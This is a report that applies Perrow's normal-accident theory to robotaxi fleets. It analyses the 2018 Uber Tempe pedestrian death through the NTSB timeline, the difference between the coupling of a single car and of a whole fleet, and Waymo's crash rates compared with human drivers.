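# Driverless vehicle fleets: single-car accidents and fleet-wide correlated failure

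## How a driverless fleet works and how Perrow classifies risky technologies

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software) does all the driving within set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. In this report, a fleet means all the driverless cars that one operator runs on shared software and services. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest fleet in the United States. In China, the main operators are Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, and two specialist firms, Pony.ai and WeRide.

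A robotaxi can hit somebody, as any car can. Many robotaxis in a fleet can also fail at about the same time because they run the same code or rely on the same service, which is mostly not a risk with privately driven cars. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted technologies by how their parts interact and how fast trouble spreads among them. His scheme predates robotaxis, and applying it to them takes some care. The first step is to establish what each car does for itself and what the cars share.

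### One trip, from request to drop-off

A passenger opens an app and enters a pickup point and a destination. The request goes to the operator's servers, where dispatch software picks a free vehicle based on things like distance, traffic and battery charge. The software then sends the vehicle the job over the mobile network.

The car also needs a map. Operators commonly prepare detailed maps in advance, marking lanes, kerbs, stop signs and traffic lights, and copy them to every vehicle. Mapping is therefore a shared service, although each car uses the copy stored in its own computer.

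From here, the car's onboard systems do the driving, repeating the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings, and software turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The software then predicts where each object might be a few seconds later. A cyclist, for example, may keep straight or swing out around a parked van. Planning software compares possible paths and selects one, and the control system turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

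A car could not sensibly wait for remote staff to do any of this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly four metres while a message goes to an American centre and back, or seven metres for a centre abroad, not counting the time a person needs to think.

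The on-board software may be unable to handle some situations by itself, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a row of cones closing the only lane. The car can then send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer it without driving the car. Waymo says its staff do not watch the cars continuously. The car starts each exchange, and the driving system can use or reject the advice. A separate team, based only in the United States, handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services and dealing with the aftermath of a collision.

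If the car still cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state its designers intend for that case. Ideally it stops at the kerb, but it can also stop in a live traffic lane.

After drop-off, the car drives empty to its next passenger or to a depot for charging and cleaning. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state regulator data that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

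Between trips, the operator can change how its cars drive by sending them new software wirelessly. One such over-the-air update can change the behaviour of every car in the fleet without work by a mechanic. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to the road safety regulator of a safety defect and its remedy. The remedy may be only a software update, so a recalled car does not always have to go to a garage.

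Each car does its own sensing, prediction, planning and braking. The whole fleet shares dispatch, map-making, remote assistance and updates, which come from outside the car.

### How large the fleets are

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. By October it had 4,000 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly out of $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Meeting that goal would have required doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so the figure is best read as an ambition.

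Most of Waymo's cars are in a few areas. Waymo discloses little about individual cities, but Bloomberg estimated around the start of September that it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Those three areas would account for well over half of the fleet, although Waymo then ran a commercial service in 13 areas.

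Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 (*小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现*, 2026). Among its competitors, WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles on 31 July, spread over 13 countries and more than 60 cities, and Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October (虎嗅网, *小马智行*, 2026).

The term "operator" is somewhat ambiguous in this business because several companies can share the work of running a fleet. 每经网 quotes Pony.ai's chief financial officer on the firm's joint fleets, which involve three companies. Pony.ai supplies the cars with their driving system, a ride-hailing platform brings the customers, and a local company manages and maintains the vehicles. Pony.ai earns a share of revenue or a licence fee. The same driving software can therefore run in the cars of several local operators, making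 the group of cars that share code larger than any one company's fleet.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's theory came out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of a reactor core melted. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that the problem lay in the design of the whole system, and he identified two properties that make a design prone to such accidents.

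The first property is interactive complexity, Perrow's term for a system's tendency to produce complex interactions. These are unplanned or unfamiliar interactions that people on the spot cannot see or cannot quickly understand. In a linear interaction, one part affects another in the expected order of production, or at least in plain view. Perrow's example of an unplanned but visible linear interaction is a crane that drops its load on a boiler, where the operator can see exactly what will follow. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Signs of complexity include parts packed close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that show the system's state only indirectly.

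The other property is coupling, a term Perrow borrowed from mechanics. Tight coupling there means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", as HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from his book. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Designers must build in any spare part or safety buffer. Loose coupling leaves slack, time and substitutes, and people find some of those substitutes on the spur of the moment. The drawback, which Perrow describes in a passage extracted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), is that designers who count on such lucky substitutes often neglect to install even quite obvious safety devices.

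Crossing the two properties gives a chart with four quadrants. These are some of Perrow's own placements:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed section from the rest, but the failure itself is easy to understand. A university is loosely coupled, but its parts affect one another in unexpected ways. These interactions do little harm because a colleague can take over a missing teacher's class and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Systems in the quadrant with nuclear plants have both problems, so people cannot work out what is happening and have no time to investigate.

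These placements are matters of degree. Perrow wrote that linear interactions predominate in every system and that complex ones are few even in the systems he called complex. For instance, he placed mining on the fairly loose side and called it only "a bit more complex" than linear. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* notes that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment, which affects many parts at once and can make them fail together. This matters for cars that share a city's streets, weather and power supply.

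A technology's position on Perrow's chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. Perrow drew policy conclusions from the chart, including that society should abandon some systems. Critics have attacked the way he placed whole industries on it, and he conceded that his reasoning might be partly circular.

The full version of Perrow's chart in *Accidents, Normal* has entries for aircraft, airways, marine transport and rail transport, but none for roads or cars. "Motor vehicles" does appear in brackets next to the post office, as an example of a single-goal government agency, but it refers to the office that issues American driving licences. Anyone who puts driverless cars in one of the chart's quadrants is therefore making their own judgement using Perrow's criteria.

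In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) place AI on a simplified version of Perrow's chart and judge the systems of the time to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled. They briefly consider what would happen if engineers joined a language model to a self-driving car. The model would have to work with the brakes and steering, which would couple it tightly to the car, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen to loosen the connection. They do not discuss how that car is connected to others.

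### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow's two properties make system accidents possible. In a system accident, which he also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in an expected sequence. Component failure accidents are far more common.

One of Perrow's cases, which Collins quotes at length in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, is a fire aboard an airliner flying at night over Iowa. A bundle of wires had chafed. Ordinarily that causes a small short circuit that a fuse handles, but this bundle happened to pass behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the appliance, which fed a much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker elsewhere in the aircraft should then have opened but did not, although later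 tests found nothing wrong with it. No warning lights came on in the cockpit. The crew could not dump fuel, so they landed 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but everyone got out.

Engineers plan for chafed wires and faulty breakers, but no one had planned for a coffee maker that would connect them. If the brakes had failed from wear on an otherwise routine landing, the aircraft might have ended up on the same patch of grass, but Perrow would have called that a component failure accident.

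Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents does not depend on how bad an accident is. He did not count the Bhopal gas leak as a system accident, though he put the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000, and he also excluded Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. In *Accidents, Normal*, he argued that people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all three cases. A death involving a driverless car may likewise be a component failure, while a harmless traffic jam may be a system accident. Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because the possibility comes with the design and more careful staff will not remove it, not because they are frequent.

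### The car or the fleet?

To place driverless cars on Perrow's chart, an analyst must first decide what counts as the "system". Perrow wrote that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), a guide to analysing the risks of AI systems, quotes this remark. It recommends repeating the analysis with different dividing lines between the AI, the larger system and the environment, because the choice affects the result.

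For robotaxis, the two obvious choices of system are the single car and the whole fleet. If the car is the system, its parts are the sensors, the software, the brakes and perhaps the link to remote staff, and the analyst asks whether these can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. If the fleet is the system, its parts are the cars, the dispatch servers, the maps, the assistance centre and the update channel, and the analyst asks whether trouble in one forces a change in the others, and how quickly.

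Whether we treat the car or the fleet as the system affects what counts as an accident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises Perrow's view that an accident starts with a local failure, which spreads until it disrupts or damages the larger system. Suppose that one robotaxi injures a pedestrian while every other car carries on. The whole system has failed if the system is the car, but if it is the fleet, one part in 4,000 has failed and the failure has not spread. Now suppose that several hundred cars stop in the street one evening without hitting anyone. Each has reached its minimal risk condition, as its designers intended, so an engineer who examined the cars one at a time might find nothing to report, because the accident is visible only across the fleet.

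## Complex interactions inside one car: the 2018 Uber death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. According to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), the inquiries that followed produced one of the most detailed public analyses of any such failure.

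Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. Unlike today's robotaxis, the car had an employee behind the wheel, the "vehicle operator", whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to build a timeline in tenths of a second. That timeline, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lets us look for complex interactions inside the software.

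### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object they detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software predicted where an object would go from the object's tracking history (its earlier recorded positions) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane.

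Uber's engineers had given no goal to objects the software classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from her observed movement and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history and started again.

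This is the NTSB timeline, slightly shortened:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
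| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

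The software detected Herzberg early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it lost the history of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as it expected a vehicle or bicycle to do, but she was walking across it.

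The software first detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature that Uber called action suppression. The engineers were worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

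After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing the one-second pause alone would probably have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds, within both limits, would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Without the build-up limit, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph, and the car might have missed her. Macrae cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear, which takes about half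 a second at a normal pace. But most of the available time had already passed in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the first sign of an emergency.

### The safeguards around the software

Volvo sold the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of an imminent collision with a car or pedestrian and then brakes automatically. This system switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands.

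Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom recreated the situation on a closed course, using a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

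With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only backup. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

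The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Some of the press reports that Macrae collected fit this explanation poorly. According to one, Uber's cars needed an intervention every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. If that figure is right, the software failed often, although most of the failures may have been harmless enough that operators still became complacent.

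Uber knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made the recording simpler. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people at the time (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have spotted a hazard, and might have discouraged the first from watching television.

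Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without a background in it. Macrae notes that Uber could also put new software on public roads before the software had passed any defined set of track tests. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) argue that self-driving systems need a safety assurance case. This should demonstrate that the developer has reduced the risk as far as possible and that the remaining risk is tolerable, which Uber was in no position to do without a safety plan.

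### Probable cause and the "moral crumple zone"

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It traced three contributing failures by Uber to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against their complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings cover the software only indirectly, through Uber's failure to assess the risk of using it.

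Putting the operator first raises a problem that Elish (2019) described in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where news coverage focused on errors by operators whose instruments had misled them. After the Tempe crash, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

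The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited, because the Tempe operator had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she was breaking a company rule. Elish's idea fits the job that Uber created better than it fits what the operator did that night. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had made its safety depend on that task and then removed the colleague who might have helped.

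It also affects how to classify the crash. An analyst who stops after finding the distracted operator will see one failed component and may never look at how the other parts interacted.

### System accident or component failure accident?

Applying Perrow's definitions to the crash means asking whether the people present could understand the interactions and whether anyone had anticipated how the failures would combine.

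Parts of the software meet the test for complexity. A wrong classification does limited harm if the software keeps a record of how the object has been moving, and losing that record matters less if the classification is stable. In Tempe, the two problems occurred together because each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the evidence of where she was going. The operator could not have seen this even if she had been watching the tablet, which displayed the route and the car's movement. Uber's engineers also relied on her to act during the second of action suppression, but the car did not alert her when it started.

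Many of the choices behind the crash also had sensible reasons. Suppressing false alarms can prevent dangerous braking in traffic. The engineers foresaw that two sets of radars and two sources of braking commands would conflict, so they switched off Volvo's system, even though this meant giving up a backup.

Macrae uses Perrow's concepts to describe the crash. He calls the sequence from misclassification to missing prediction to late braking a "failure cascade", in which trouble in one function disables the next. He calls action suppression a "disruption amplifier" because it let an ordinary event, a person crossing a road, grow into a critical one. Complexity and coupling form only one of his five groups of causes. The others are organisational, technological, cultural and epistemic (gaps in what Uber knew or learned about its own system).

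The work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson further supports reading the crash as a system accident. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, she argues that software involved in accidents has nearly always done what its specification required, but that the specification was usually wrong or incomplete. In one of her examples, a test pilot in an F-16 on the runway gave the command to raise the landing gear, and the computer raised it because the software lacked a necessary check for whether the aircraft's weight was on its wheels.

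Much of what happened in Tempe follows this pattern. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It dropped the tracking history, delayed braking and then did not brake hard, all as designed. The repeated misclassification fits less well, since no engineer would have specified that. It was a limitation in one part of the system, and Uber should have expected such limitations in experimental software.

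Leveson also defines a system accident more broadly than Perrow does. Her definition covers accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of individual ones, even if people could have foreseen those interactions. The behaviour of Uber's software would fit this definition fairly easily.

The crash is hard to call a normal accident under Perrow's definition, mainly because it was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software had no proper provision for this hazard. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, objected to the word "accident" and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Even Macrae, who uses Perrow's vocabulary, describes pedestrians crossing the street as an easily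 anticipated hazard. Uber's weak safety management also looks like the kind of mistake that led Perrow to exclude Bhopal and Chernobyl.

A defender of the system-accident reading could reply that people can foresee each factor in an accident without foreseeing how the factors will combine, as in Perrow's airliner fire. The NTSB does not report that anyone at Uber had realised how a rapid series of classification changes would affect the prediction of a pedestrian's path.

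The unforeseen interaction explains why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path, but not why that failure was fatal. Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes and had put a person in the car to catch them, whatever their cause. That person then failed in a way that Uber had already caught 18 times. On Perrow's definition, the crash as a whole is better described as a component failure accident, although it contained some complex interactions. The same software failure in a car with nobody at the wheel would be harder to classify, because there would be no operator whose inattention contributed to the crash.

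### Tight coupling inside the car

How to classify the accident is debatable, but the car's internal systems were clearly tightly coupled. The software had to detect, classify, predict and plan in that order before it could brake, and a delay at any step used up time that the later steps needed. The software also ran out of alternatives quickly. It still had a plan to steer to the right of Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

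Some of the tight coupling comes from physics. At 44 mph (71 kilometres an hour), a car covers about 20 metres every second, and nobody can halt the process to investigate. Uber's design also made the coupling tighter. Action suppression was supposed to provide slack by giving the software time to rule out a false alarm, but when the hazard was real, it used up most of the remaining slack.

Several of the changes that Uber made after the crash gave the car more time or another way out:

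- The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
- Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up to four times its old value.
- Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.
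- A second employee returned to the car, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which loosened the coupling without any change to the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case it knew in detail. The result is good evidence that Uber had repaired the known defects, but little evidence about whether others remained.

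The coupling did not extend to other cars. Uber kept 40 test cars of the same model in Tempe, and the collision did not force any of them to brake, wait or change route. Uber stopped road testing at all its sites the next day, but it chose to do this as a precaution. Such decisions matter more for a fleet in commercial service, as the Cruise accident of 2023 showed.

At the time of the crash, Uber's whole fleet of 2017 XC90s used the same system, so every car had the same defects. Uber's records for the previous 18 months list 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian in any of them. Earlier versions of the software may have behaved differently, but the record suggests that a defect can be present across a fleet for a long time before one car meets the situation that triggers it.

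## Loose coupling between cars and the limited harm of one crash

Driverless cars are mostly separate machines, and a crash usually harms only the people near it. In Perrow's terms, the cars are loosely coupled. The Tempe crash, for example, did not force Uber's other cars to stop. But the degree of coupling depends on where the cars are, and loose coupling supports fewer conclusions about safety than it seems to.

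### Perrow's signs of coupling, applied to two cars

Two robotaxis from the same fleet on different streets are loosely coupled by all of Perrow's signs, which include slack, time and available substitutes. If one breaks down, the other does not have to do anything. The stranded passenger can wait a few minutes while the dispatch software sends a replacement. The operator has plenty to choose from, since one car in a fleet of 4,000 is 0.025 percent of its capacity. The passenger can also hail a taxi, catch a bus or walk, none of which the operator had to arrange. Trips by different cars can happen in any order, and a flat tyre or a dead lidar disables only the car that has it.

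When one car follows another in the same lane at 65 mph (105 kilometres an hour), each covers 29 metres a second, so a two-second gap is 58 metres of road. That gap is the only buffer between them. If the car in front hits something and stops dead, the one behind has about two seconds to brake or swerve. It cannot wait, and if the next lane is full, it can only brake.

The coupling between two cars changes from minute to minute with their speeds and the distance between them, and has little to do with who owns them. A robotaxi in traffic is tightly coupled to the vehicles directly ahead of and behind it, which usually belong to someone else.

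### Three meanings of "limited harm"

The claim that car crashes do limited harm can mean that each crash has few victims, that crashes have few victims in total, or that one crash does not set off others. Only the third concerns coupling, and any of the three can be true while the other two are false.

Most car crashes have few victims. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 6.73 million police-reported crashes and 36,560 deaths in the United States in 2018, or one death for every 184 crashes. Perrow was mainly worried about systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. *Accidents, Normal* argues that even dangerous plants rarely cause such catastrophes, because several conditions must coincide, such as a large volume of toxic or explosive material, people living nearby and no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20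 years that had the same potential, but the other conditions were missing.

Loose coupling between vehicles does not keep the number of victims in a single crash low. That number depends on what the vehicles weigh and carry and on who is nearby. A robotaxi carries a few passengers and nothing especially toxic, but a bus carries dozens of people, and a heavy truck may carry fuel. A fuel tanker running the same driving software would be as loosely coupled to distant vehicles as a robotaxi is, but its worst crash would be far worse. A robotaxi could also force a loaded bus off the road.

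Road crashes have many victims in total. In the United States, they killed 36,560 people in 2018, or about 100 a day. Nearly all of those crashes were unconnected, and hardly any would count as a catastrophe under Perrow's definition. But Americans drove 3.24 trillion miles that year, so even a small risk per mile produced a large total.

### When trouble spreads from car to car

A pile-up is the clearest exception to the claim that one crash does not set off others. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a small one. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The crash killed a person in one of the waiting cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. The cars were close together and had no time to move, so the impact passed along the line. On a freeway in fog, a chain like this can continue as long as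 vehicles keep arriving too fast to stop within the distance their drivers can see.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides some evidence on whether driverless cars are in fewer of these chains. It found that Waymo's cars were in 0.18 crashes of three or more vehicles per million miles, against 0.63 for human drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often overall, but about the same share of their crashes involved three or more vehicles (14 percent, against 16 percent for human drivers). The study covers only nine such Waymo crashes and excludes freeways, where the worst pile-ups happen.

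A stopped car can also harm people far away without touching anything. Suppose that a robotaxi stops in a street with parked cars on both sides, and an ambulance comes up behind it and cannot get past. A human driver would probably reverse or mount the kerb, but the robotaxi may need advice from remote staff first. The delay could harm a patient several kilometres away who needs urgent care.

Robotaxis can also block one another. Suppose one stops in a single-lane street, a second pulls up behind it, and a third arrives from the opposite direction. Human drivers usually resolve this by waving and reversing. If all three cars follow the same rule, such as waiting until the path is clear, none of them will move. The first stop forced the other two, which is coupling in Perrow's sense, even without a shared server or a bad update. Such blockages should become more common as fleets grow, because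 more of the vehicles around each robotaxi will be robotaxis. Collisions between cars in the same fleet have been rare and minor so far. Teoh and colleagues mention two sideswipes between Cruise cars, in April and May 2023.

In all these cases, trouble spreads through shared road space. A pile-up or blocked street stays in one place, so the fleet's cars in other districts can keep driving, although delays may reach further. A city-wide fleet is therefore loosely coupled physically, with tight coupling only in small areas and for short periods.

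### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The total harm depends on how often driverless cars crash. The largest body of evidence on this is Waymo's Safety Impact page, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Both the Waymo and human rates include crashes that were someone else's fault.

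| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −85% to −77% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the benchmark is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, so late reports could raise the count. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

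The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by a Waymo team, Kusano and colleagues. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's current figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction for front-to-rear crashes is much smaller, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

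The IIHS study helps explain this difference. Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle in front (two crashes), but other vehicles ran into them more often (13 crashes). They were hit from behind at a rate 40 percent below the human rate, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. The software has much more control over the gap in front of the car than over the gap behind it.

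Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, but most human drivers would never report such contact to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio was 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries it was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), which is very close to Waymo's own result.

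Even with a lower crash rate than human drivers, a large fleet would be in many crashes. If each of the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have drove as much as its average car did in February 2026, the fleet would cover nearly 1.4 billion miles a year. At Waymo's current rate, it would be in about 930 injury crashes a year, or two to three a day. Human drivers would be in about 5,200 over the same distance.

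The total could also rise if robotaxis add traffic. *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, by the advocacy group Open Plans, warns of more miles driven without passengers. But Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced before the number of these crashes went up.

### Disputes about the comparison

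*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that even when crashes are divided by miles, the comparison with human drivers depends on how researchers construct the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes and the extra weight it gives to busy districts, while the lower IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark, so it has the advantage under either one, though the size of that advantage varies greatly.

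Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its figures also count injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injuries.

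The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a driverless service "safe". In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College, working with Open Plans, compared Waymo with professional drivers and found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Gothamist reports that the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data on such crashes.

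Miller rejects the finding and notes that the San Francisco pile-up, in which an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light, makes up a third of the statistical case. If the Waymo rate is based on three crashes, the ratio of 1.5 has an interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 from chance alone, which is too wide to show which group has the higher rate. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, even though Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard, but this comparison is weak evidence of whether Waymo meets it. City Journal, which also criticizes the report, says the report largely concedes that robotaxis are safer than the typical human driver.

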